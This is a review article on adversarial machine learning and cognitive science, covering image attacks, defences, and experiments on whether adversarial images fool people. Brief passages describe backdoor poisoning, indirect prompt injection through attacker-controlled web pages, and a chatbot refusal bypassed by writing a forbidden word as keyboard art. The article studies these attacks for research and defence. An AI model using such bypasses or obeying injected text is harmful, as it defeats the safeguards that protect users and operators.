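# Cognitive science and behavioural decision research in adversarial machine learning

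## What adversarial machine learning and the study of human decisions each examine

Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against those attacks. An attacker might alter a photograph slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it, or add misleading messages to the data a spam filter learns from. Cognitive science studies how people perceive, remember and reason. Behavioural decision research, which overlaps with it, uses experiments to study how people judge and choose, and how far they depart from models of rational choice. In adversarial machine learning, people supply the correct labels, look at the altered inputs, mount the attacks and act on the models' outputs. Whether research on people has improved the field is a separate question, and the answer depends on what each side measures.

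The attacks are older than today's neural networks. Researchers showed in 2004 that spammers could defeat simple spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to attack neural networks and related models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that more than 11,000 papers on the subject were posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

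### Attacks and threat models

Some attacks take place during training. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes training data, either to make the model worse in general or to make it fail on chosen cases. A backdoor is a poisoning attack with a trigger. The attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class, so the model learns to associate the patch with that class. The model behaves normally on images without the patch.

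Other attacks change the input to a trained model and leave the model itself unchanged. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, usually by a change people would ignore. This change is called a perturbation. Perturbations can also be physical. In published experiments, attackers have printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition and put black and white stickers on road signs. With language models the input is text, and the best-known attack is prompt injection, which exploits the way an application combines its own trusted instructions with text from other sources. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a web page or document that the model will read, without interacting with the model directly.

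A claim that a model is secure means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to change. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its internal parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, but this is often enough. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target. This works because an attack made for one system can also succeed against another, which is called transfer.

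The threat model for images normally includes a perturbation budget, a numerical limit on the size of the change. One common limit applies to each pixel separately. If the budget is 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the attacker may make every pixel lighter or darker by up to 0.1.

### The fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses simple arithmetic to show that many small changes to the inputs can together overturn a linear classifier's decision. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and decides by whether the total is positive or negative.

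Suppose a classifier takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, so 784 inputs, and every weight has a size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. It gives the image a score of 0.5, which puts it in the positive class. An attacker wants a negative score and can change each pixel by at most 0.1. The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.1 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all 784 together lower it by 0.784. The new score is 0.5 − 0.784 = −0.284, which puts the image in the negative class.

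In general, an attacker with a budget ε can move the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average weight size and n is the number of inputs. With a hundred times as many inputs and weights of the same size, the attacker would need only a hundredth of the change per pixel to move the score equally far. Random noise moves the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. If each of the 784 pixels moved up or down by 0.1 at random, the score would typically shift by about 0.028, far too little to overturn a margin of 0.5.

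For a neural network the attacker replaces the weights with a gradient, a list showing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each input. The perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

where J is the error measure used in training, θ the model's parameters, x the input and y its correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, and ε sets the size of the step. This is the fast gradient sign method. On a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, it is the most damaging attack possible within the budget, and Goodfellow and colleagues saw the error rate go from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25. A neural network trained to read all ten digits got 89.4% of the attacked images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

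They concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because the networks behave too much like linear models. The attack works well, but there is evidence against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network is linear near an input, and found more non-linearity in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The hand calculation is therefore exact for the linear classifier but only a rough guide to a deep network. Other explanations start from the geometry of the boundaries between classes.

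### Defences and how to test them

The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted clean and attacked digits equally and kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size made little difference (two versions had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%), so the benefit came from aiming the perturbations. Attacks also transferred less well between models. The retrained model misclassified 19.6% of the examples made against the original, while the original misclassified 40.9% of those made against the retrained model.

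The 17.9% error rate comes from a test with a single-step attack, so it does not prove that the model now withstands four attacks in five. An attacker can also take many small steps, bringing the image back inside the budget after each one. Researchers therefore report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. This figure can fall later if somebody finds a better attack, even if the model has not changed.

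Published defences have repeatedly been broken. Some work by gradient masking, which hides or scrambles the gradient an attacker follows but doesn't remove the model's errors. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training against the single-step attack has this problem, and describes a batch of defences that were accepted at a major conference in 2018 and broken shortly after the acceptance decision. The remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, and Vassilev and colleagues cite this work as a model for evaluation. Any defence borrowed from human vision or reasoning has to pass the same test, even if it is biologically plausible.

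Adversarial training with stronger attacks has held up better than most other defences, though it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Another defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most frequent answer. This mathematically guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result, but a perturbation's numerical size is not the same as how noticeable it is to a person.

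### What the human sciences measure

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. One of its basic measures is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person detects at least half the time. Over a wide range, this threshold is a roughly constant proportion of the starting level, a regularity known as Weber's law. Someone who can only just tell a weight of 102 grams from one of 100 grams should therefore need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200.

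Behavioural decision research studies people's choices, and its findings often take the form of a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm. One norm is that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the certain option read "200 people will be saved", 72% of 152 respondents preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. A second group of 155 saw the same programmes described by deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

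The numbers of living and dead are the same in both versions. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal, called a framing effect, with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, each further unit matters less than the one before, and losses weigh more than gains of equal size. The value of a risky option with possible outcomes x and y is w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y), where v is the subjective value of an outcome and w is the weight a person gives to its probability, p or q. People tend to avoid risk when outcomes are described as lives saved, which they see as gains, and to seek it when outcomes are described as deaths, which they see as losses. The disease was imaginary and the respondents filled in questionnaires in a classroom, but Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

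A default effect is a change in people's choices caused by changing what happens if they do nothing. In an online experiment on organ donation, 161 people imagined moving to a new state and could change their donor status with a click. When the default was not to donate, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default. Changing a default is one kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing options or changing their payoffs. Agreeing to donate does not necessarily lead to a transplant, and a later review, *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019), found that presumed consent is only one of many factors in the number of organs donated. Similarly, in security research, a shift in someone's answer in an experiment may not lead to a loss for a victim.

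### The human judge inside the definition

Adversarial machine learning's central definition, that of an adversarial example, already relies on a claim about people. Wiyatno and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that causes a model to make a mistake "despite resembling a valid input to a human". Vassilev and colleagues likewise explain that people still assign the altered image to its original class. Their glossary, however, doesn't mention people and defines an adversarial example only as a modified input that makes the model misclassify or misbehave.

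Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, object to defining adversarial examples by human perception. If an adversarial example had to be imperceptible, or had to produce an answer that differs from human judgement, the definition would rule out examples that fool humans before anyone ran an experiment. They instead define an adversarial example by the mistake it causes. Identifying a mistake is straightforward for some tasks, such as deciding whether a number is prime, because the correct answer does not depend on what people think. It is harder for photographs, so they use the label that people gave the unaltered image and assume that a small perturbation does not change the true class.

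Their objection is a good one, but it only removes invisibility from the definition. Human judgement is still the standard of correctness. Only experiments with people can distinguish three cases that are easily confused: a viewer may not notice any change, may see the speckle clearly and still say "cat", or may hesitate, which puts the original label in doubt.

### Four routes from research on people

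The most direct contribution from the study of human decisions would be to test which changes people notice, which could give perturbation budgets a firmer basis. These budgets have often been set on other grounds. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore changes too small for an 8-bit image file to record, a threshold that depends on storage rather than eyesight. For handwritten digits they allowed a much larger budget and remarked that people can read the altered images without difficulty, which is probably true but was not tested experimentally. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used attack toolkit, points out that a larger budget makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect, so an attacker has reasons to want both a large budget and a small one.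 A uniform cap per pixel also ignores Weber's law, which implies that the visibility of a change depends on the starting level.

Human perception might also suggest defences. Elsayed and colleagues draw an analogy with object recognition, which engineers believed was possible before they had working programs because the brain could do it. If the brain resists a class of attacks that defeats neural networks, some mechanism of resistance exists and engineers can look for it. The eye sees sharply only near the centre of gaze, the visual cortex has far more feedback connections than forward ones, and people move their eyes around a scene rather than seeing it as one still image. Any or none of these differences might matter for robustness. If the brain is also fooled, Elsayed and colleagues suggest that researchers should perhaps spend less effort on robust models and more on systems that stay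 secure when a component fails.

A third use is to predict where AI agents go wrong. An agent here is a program that takes actions towards a goal, such as a language model that shops or handles email for its user. In both framing effects and adversarial examples, a change that ought not to matter changes the answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case that resembles both, in which a chatbot refuses a request containing a forbidden word but complies when the word appears as a picture made of keyboard characters. Decision research offers a long list of other such changes, including changes to wording and defaults, and an attacker who controls a web page can make many of them. But agents may not share human biases. A model might be unaffected by a frame that sways most people and yet respond to a change no person would notice, so the items on the list are hypotheses to test.

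Research can also examine the people around the model, both those who attack it and those who rely on it. Threat models generally cover what an attacker could do in much more detail than what attackers choose to do. In a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites built to steal information such as passwords), researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using gradients or any other form of optimisation. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, using methods that included masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. These records suggest that effort and convenience shape attacks at least as much as mathematical strength does, although they cover only attempts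 that somebody caught. The phishing defence also depended on people, since the detector passed its uncertain cases to security analysts, whose judgement then decided whether the attack succeeded.

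## Experiments that show adversarial images to people

Experiments that show adversarial images to people can test whether they notice the change, whether they can guess the machine's wrong answer, or whether they make the same error themselves. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone can notice the change and guess the machine's answer without being fooled.

### Brief viewing

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial images also fool people. Their white-box method follows a model's gradient, which nobody can measure in a brain, so they relied on transfer from models to people. They built each perturbation against ten image classifiers at once, reasoning that a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another. For the main test, they kept only the images that fooled all ten. They also gave the models a "retinal layer", which blurs an image towards its edges,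 as the eye does. Without it, an attack might depend on fine detail that never reaches the viewer's brain.

The photographs came from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, about an eighth of the range, which is enough for a person to see. Thirty-eight people looked at a cross in the middle of a screen and then saw a photograph for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). Ten flashes of a random black and white pattern followed, to cut short their processing of the picture. The participants then pressed one of two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog".

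When images are shown this briefly, people make mistakes even with clean photographs, so a small extra influence can show up in the error rate. Brief viewing also leaves the brain's feedback connections little time to act, which may make human vision more like a network in which signals travel only forwards.

To test whether attacked photographs are harder to recognise simply because they are noisier, Elsayed and colleagues also showed people photographs with the same perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation is just as strong but no longer lines up with the object. It changed the answers of two further models on at most 1.5% of images, while the unflipped attack succeeded on 57% to 89%. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on attacked photographs than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate on attacked photographs than on those with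 the flipped perturbation.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) republished the experiment with an effect size. Across all three pairs of categories, the intact attack raised the error rate 4 to 9 percentage points above the rate for flipped perturbations (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of the data, was 0.66, between the values psychologists usually call medium (0.5) and large (0.8).

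A higher error rate doesn't prove that people saw the attack's target class. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with slightly larger perturbations, at 40 steps, on images for which neither available answer was right. In a cat and dog session, a participant might see an aeroplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog" and have to press "cat" or "dog" anyway. If the perturbation were only noise, people would choose its target half the time. They chose it significantly more often for all three pairs, with the strongest bias for spiders and snakes and the weakest for the vegetables. The bias was clear in quick responses, but in the slowest third it was too small to distinguish from chance.

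How the attack worked on people is less certain. Elsayed and colleagues informally noticed that it broke up the edges of objects, added new edges and changed textures. It also used dark regions, where the same change in pixel value can look larger, consistent with Weber's law.

Elsayed and colleagues were confident that viewers with unlimited time would not be fooled, but their evidence was thin. It came mostly from looking at the pictures and from an email survey in which 13 people judged a spider that many participants had taken for a snake. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog task without a time limit on 50 people recruited online. The error rate was 13.5% when the perturbation was intact and 8.9% when it was flipped, so some of the errors persist even with unlimited viewing time. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that part of the original effect may have occurred because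 the perturbation covered features that people need to tell the animals apart.

### Altered digits without a time limit

Harding, Rajivan and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions on Targeted and Non-Targeted Adversarial Samples*, pointed out that the evidence for transfer to humans came from a single task with exposures of about 70 milliseconds. Their team, which included Cleotilde Gonzalez's decision-making laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, ran two experiments with handwritten digits, each with 300 online participants, and gave people as much time as they wanted.

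One experiment used a targeted attack, which changes the most useful pixels until the model outputs a particular wrong digit. The other used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel to produce any wrong answer. Participants in both experiments did 70 trials of each of three tasks: naming single digits, judging whether two images showed the same digit, and rating the similarity of two images from 0 to 10.

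People named 94.2% of the digits correctly after the targeted attack and 82.7% after the fast gradient sign method, compared with 96.8% and 97.8% for unaltered digits. When people compared an altered digit with its original, they correctly answered "same" 97.9% of the time for the targeted attack and 95.0% of the time for the fast gradient sign method.

Harding and colleagues concluded that non-targeted attacks interfere more with human perception. Their data can't establish this, because the attacks had also changed the two sets of images by very different amounts. They measured the change by adding up the differences over all 784 pixels, counting a switch from black to white as 1. The average was 54 for the targeted images and about 296 for the non-targeted images. Spread evenly, 296 is a change of 0.38 per pixel, well above the limit of 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues had used on images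 of digits like these. Harding and colleagues mention the larger perturbation as a possible explanation for their result.

The naming results also do not show that people make the same errors as the model. Harding and colleagues report how often people were wrong, but not whether they gave the model's wrong digit, and heavy smudging would also cause people to make mistakes.

The similarity ratings are more informative because they relate directly to whether people notice the change. For the targeted attack, the rating of an altered digit against its original fell by about 0.021 points for each unit of change, or nearly two points on the ten-point scale between the least altered image (14 units) and the most altered (100). The amount of change had no significant effect on how well people named the digits or judged them to be the same.

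The attack's inventors had concluded that people cannot perceive its perturbations, since people kept giving the original labels. Harding and colleagues' ratings show that this does not follow, because participants could see the alteration, and even grade its size, while still reading the digit correctly.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can predict a machine's mistakes. They told online participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers. They recruited 1,800 people across eight experiments and set no time limit for answering.

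Half of the experiments used 48 "fooling images", which are patterns that show no real object but that a classifier labels with high confidence. For example, it might label a golden blob "bagel". In the first experiment, participants chose between the machine's label and one taken at random from another image, and they picked the machine's 74% of the time.

A random label is easy to reject because almost anything golden and round looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone made the choice harder by pairing the machine's top-ranked label with its second-ranked label, such as "bagel" with "pretzel", and in another experiment by offering all 48 labels at once. To check whether the result depended on imagining a machine's point of view, they asked a new group "What is this?" with the same 48 labels.

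The remaining experiments used other attacks. In one, people matched labels to images that looked like coloured television static. In another, they saw altered digits and had to say how the machine had classified each one, with the original digit excluded. A third used photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and the last used computer-rendered objects whose surface texture caused a classifier to mislabel them from several angles.

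Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate the average share of images on which a participant and the machine agreed. The two measures give very different impressions of how much people agreed with the machine.

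| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static, eight images to match | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
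| Altered digits, original digit excluded | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with altered texture, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The gap is widest in the two experiments that gave participants 48 labels to choose from. Someone guessing blindly would match the machine on one image out of 48 on average, so two matches are enough to count as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of participants would count as agreeing with the machine even if they were blindfolded. None of the 335 participants analysed in these two experiments agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

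A few images accounted for much of the agreement between people and the machine. One that the machine labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. When Dujmović and colleagues ranked the labels by how many people chose them, the machine's label came ninth or tenth on average.

They suspected that people were making educated guesses from colour and simple shapes, and tested this with ten of the fooling images, each shown with four possible labels. One group of 100 people saw the machine's label among three random ones and chose it 49.8% of the time. Another 100 saw it among three labels that shared an obvious feature with the image. For example, an image with a glowing orange curve, which the machine had labelled "volcano", came with the alternatives "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". This group chose the machine's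 label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. The machine had assigned its labels with more than 99% confidence, choosing from a thousand categories.

In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues kept the same categories but changed the images. If people and the classifier represented penguins in similar ways, one fooling image for "penguin" should work about as well as another. After a preliminary study, the researchers chose the best and worst images for each of ten categories. Agreement was far above chance for the best images and significantly below chance for the worst. In further experiments, they found types of fooling image for which overall agreement was no better than chance. Agreement was low and variable even for images that fooled several networks.

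Zhou and Firestone's basic finding holds despite this criticism. Average agreement was above chance in all eight experiments, so people have some information about how a machine will go wrong. But the reanalysis undermines the further suggestion that humans and machines recognise these images in a similar way, because how well people guess depends heavily on which images and wrong answers the experimenter offers. This dependence matters for Zhou and Firestone's proposal that people could help defend against attacks. Someone looking at a defaced speed-limit sign has only a few plausible numbers to consider, but with an arbitrary photograph they might have to consider thousands of objects.

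None of this shows that people make the error themselves. As Zhou and Firestone point out, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Their participants could tell what an image looked like from what it was, whereas the classifier had to pick a label from its list whatever it was shown. Even the group who were asked "What is this?" had to choose one of 48 labels for a pattern with no correct answer. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could guess the machine's answer in the best-known kind of adversarial example, where thousands of tiny changes to a picture of a panda cause the classifier to label it a "gibbon".

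### Small changes and the forced-choice task

Veerabadran and colleagues studied those tiny changes, limiting each pixel's change to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255 and putting no limit on viewing time. Participants saw two nearly identical versions of one photograph side by side and chose which looked more like a particular thing. For example, the photograph might show an omelette, with one version pushed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants would choose which looked more like a cat.

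This absurd-sounding question creates a forced-choice task, in which the participant must pick one of a few given answers. Such a task can reveal an influence too small to change an ordinary answer. As an invented example, suppose the photograph gives a viewer 10 units of evidence for "omelette" and 1 unit for "cat". Each amount fluctuates from one look to the next with a standard deviation of 1. The attack raises the evidence for "cat" to 1.07.

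If somebody asks what the picture shows, the viewer compares 10 with 1.07 and says "omelette". A random fluctuation would reverse that answer less than once in a billion times, with or without the attack. When the viewer has to say which of two versions is more like a cat, the evidence for "omelette" is the same in both and drops out. What remains is a comparison of 1.07 with 1. In signal detection theory, the standard account of such choices, the probability of picking the attacked version is

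P = Φ(0.07 / √2) ≈ 0.52

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two noisy amounts. The viewer picks the attacked version 52% of the time and would never call it a cat. Nobody could detect this bias in one person's hundred choices. It takes about 2,500 choices for 52% to stand two standard errors above an even split, so experimenters have to pool many people's answers.

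Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias of this size. With changes of no more than 2 steps, participants in the omelette type of experiment chose the version predicted by the attack on 52% of trials. A neural network not used to make the images chose it on 85.3%. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

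The experiment came in three versions, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, because each version on its own left room for another explanation:

- In one, both pictures showed, say, a cat, and the attack had made one more cat-like and the other less so for the models. The question was natural, but the attack might simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other.
- In another, the alternative was the same photograph with the perturbation flipped from left to right. This matched the strength and texture of the change. The attacked version did look more distorted, but a control experiment indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.
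- In the version with two targets, people saw the same pair with different questions. They gave different answers when asked about cats and about trucks, so they were not just picking the stranger picture.

Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points above an even split in the first version and 5 to 7 in the other two (95% confidence intervals). It grew with perturbation size. Images that affected an independent model more also tended to affect people more, though the rank correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29).

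The result is consistent across versions of the experiment. However, people made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single images, even with changes of 16 steps. The forced-choice experiments therefore show that people are sensitive to the same signal as the machine, but not that they make the same error. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that even a weak bias could matter across a large population. They ask whether an attack could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but this is unknown because they tested only objects and animals, such as trucks and cats.

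Lepori and Firestone (2022) use sound to make a related case for sensitive measures in *Can You Hear Me Now?* They studied audio commands that speech-recognition software understands but that listeners reportedly hear as noise. People who couldn't write down the words could often still tell the commands from closely matched non-speech, finish a familiar phrase after hearing its start in this form, or solve a simple sum presented the same way. Much of what people perceive is hard for them to report, while a machine's output can be read directly, so asking people only for a free description can make them seem more different from machines than they are. Forced-choice tests carry the opposite risk, because readers may mistake a tiny bias in people's answers for an illusion that people share with machines.

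Veerabadran and colleagues also used the method to compare models. They made perturbations with two kinds of network that were about equally accurate and had learned from the same images. Convolutional networks apply small filters across a picture, a design that partly follows the visual cortex. Self-attention networks divide the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other, which has no such biological model. The researchers then asked 396 people which of two attacked images looked more like the target. (Controversial stimuli, images on which two models confidently disagree, serve a similar purpose.)

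People preferred the images made with self-attention networks (d = 0.91), whose perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely. This preference counts against the idea that people and networks share the sensitivity because they are wired alike. Veerabadran and colleagues think they share it because both pick up subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They also found no strong, reliable benefit from the retinal layer, which Elsayed and colleagues had suspected was important.

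### Images made with robust models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, came much closer to making people commit the error. Small perturbations made with ordinary networks left people's judgements of what an image showed largely stable, but small perturbations made with adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted them. The perturbations from adversarially trained networks could also steer people towards a category chosen in advance.

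An ordinary network probably relies partly on patterns that mean little to people, so an attacker can fool it by changing those. Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to such patterns, so the attacker has to alter features that people use as well. If this is right, an attack made on a more robust model may transfer to people better.

The finding also makes it harder to say when viewers are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues could say that their participants were wrong because people with more time still gave the original label. That check fails once a perturbation changes the considered judgement of most viewers. If careful observers call an altered picture of a cat a dog, they may have been fooled, or the picture may have become a picture of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that anyone trying to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard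 of truth than human labels.

### Whether people have adversarial examples of their own

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that no true adversarial examples for humans are known. For machines, they note, an attacker can take almost any photograph and any wrong category and find a tiny perturbation that makes a standard network assign the photograph to that category. In their example, a common network labels a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, although no pixel has changed by more than 1% of the brightness range.

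People would be vulnerable in the same sense only if a change of that size made them see a crocodile in the bananas. Wichmann and Geirhos believe this is impossible and call their view the crocodile conjecture. Their main reason is that people rely heavily on shape to recognise objects, and a tiny perturbation cannot move an object's outline. They concede that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

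Wichmann and Geirhos also object to a loose use of the word "adversarial". Hard photographs, ambiguous pictures and visual illusions all mislead people, but each depends on a particular image. One picture in Elsayed and colleagues' paper shows a cat that already looked rather like a dog, and a change of only 8 steps made it look more so, even on long inspection. Wichmann and Geirhos count this as an ambiguous image, whereas attacks on networks are alarming because they work on unambiguous ones.

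Wichmann and Geirhos therefore do not consider the brief-viewing experiment a test of ordinary object recognition. Participants were right only about 75% of the time before any attack, in a task where guessing gives 50%. They always chose between similar things, such as a spider and a snake, and the pictures extended well beyond the centre of gaze. Wichmann and Geirhos do consider these choices sensible for detecting a small effect.

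The test they say would change their minds is a forced choice between "banana" and "crocodile", with the image in central vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and no pixel changed by more than 1%. None of the experiments above meets all of these conditions. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes about twelve times as large. Veerabadran and colleagues' smallest perturbations, at 2 steps out of 255, were within the limit, and viewing time was unlimited. But their participants compared two pictures, which didn't require them to mistake what either one showed. Gaziv and colleagues produced the strongest effect on what people reported, but they limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel, so their result doesn't directly test the conjecture.

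The evidence supports Wichmann and Geirhos on the practical difference between people and standard networks. It gives weaker support to the claim that human adversarial examples are impossible, because nobody has been able to search for them properly. Every perturbation in these experiments was made for a model, and researchers in adversarial machine learning don't consider a defence robust merely because it resists attacks made for other systems. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people with time to look may be fundamentally more robust, perhaps because of feedback in the brain, or may have weaknesses of their own that attacks on forward-only networks don't exploit.

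Zhou and Firestone add that people may resist the smallest perturbations simply because the eye cannot resolve them. If so, we can learn little from their resistance about how the brain recognises objects, and a network that receives every pixel exactly would not gain the same resistance just by recognising objects as people do. An experimenter could test human vision more directly by using people's answers to choose each new perturbation, but this would take a very large number of trials because answers vary from one showing to the next and depend on what came before.

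## Comparing robust classifiers with human judgement

Robust networks may still sort images differently from people, even if they rely more on features that people also use, as Gaziv and colleagues' experiment suggests. Adversarial training covers only images a small distance from the training photographs. Nearly all possible images lie farther away, and the training doesn't directly constrain how the network labels them.

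Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, describe the gap between classifiers and human judgement in terms of sets of images. A robust classifier labels as "cat" every image that people cannot tell apart from a given photograph of a cat, but it may also give that label to many images in which nobody would see a cat. In the extreme case, a program that answered "cat" to everything would withstand every attack on a photograph of a cat. Robust accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that a classifier's categories match people's, so researchers have to compare the two directly.

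### Images on which two models disagree

Accurate models mostly agree on ordinary test photographs, so these are a poor basis for comparing the models with human judgement. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) instead uses images on which two models confidently disagree. The experimenter gives each model a different target class, such as 7 for model A and 3 for model B. A program starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the image to raise A's confidence in 7 and B's confidence in 3. People then judge what the finished image shows.

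In its simplest form, the score that the program tries to raise is

c(x) = min{ p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that model A gives to the class 7 for image x. The score is the smaller of the two probabilities, so an image that convinces only one model scores badly. If A is 99% confident in 7 and B only 10% confident in 3, the score is 0.10. If both are 90% confident, it is 0.90.

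Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, Golan and colleagues don't have to assume that a small perturbation leaves an image's true class unchanged, and they don't need a perturbation budget. If one model classifies an image as a 7 and the other as a 3, at least one of them is wrong whatever the true class is, and people's answers show which.

Thirty people rated images of handwritten digits and sixty rated small colour photographs. The best predictor of the digit ratings was a generative model, which learns what images of each class look like rather than only how to tell the classes apart. On the photographs, a hybrid of the two approaches predicted best, followed by two adversarially trained networks. On the controversial photographs alone, the difference between the hybrid and the adversarially trained networks was not significant. Every model fell short of the noise ceiling, the best score a model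 could reach given how much people disagree with one another.

When an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one classified an image differently, people tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. Images that two robust networks classified differently often looked like nothing at all. These images test categories less directly, because nobody had trained the classifiers to recognise images that contain no object.

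### Four robust classifiers and sixty people

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made controversial images that contain object-like forms. They used four classifiers with high robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were self-attention networks (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were adversarially trained with changes of up to 4 out of 255 intensity levels per pixel, and their robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%.

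The researchers adjusted the input to BigGAN, an image generator that turns a list of numbers into something resembling a photograph, rather than adjusting pixels. They searched over 130 numbers, of which 128 control the appearance of the image and two control the mix of the target classes. In each of up to 500 rounds, an evolutionary algorithm scored 22 candidates and moved the next candidates towards the better ones. The algorithm needs only the classifiers' outputs, so gradient masking cannot prevent it from finding errors.

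The search looked for an input u that minimises

L(u) = −log f₁(A | x(u)) − log f₂(B | x(u))

where x(u) is the generated image, f₁(A | x(u)) is the probability that one classifier gives to its target class A, and f₂(B | x(u)) is the probability that the other gives to its target class B. Suppose A is "lion" and B is "race car". If each classifier gives its target a probability of 0.9, the total is 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.1, the total is 0.01 + 2.30 = 2.31. The total approaches zero only when both are confident.

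The four classifiers form six pairs, and the eight categories (a bird, a frog, a dog, a lion and four kinds of vehicle) form 56 ordered pairs of targets. Reznik and colleagues ran the search at least eight times for each combination of classifier pair and target pair and kept the three images with the highest scores, using the same minimum rule as Golan and colleagues. This gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images.

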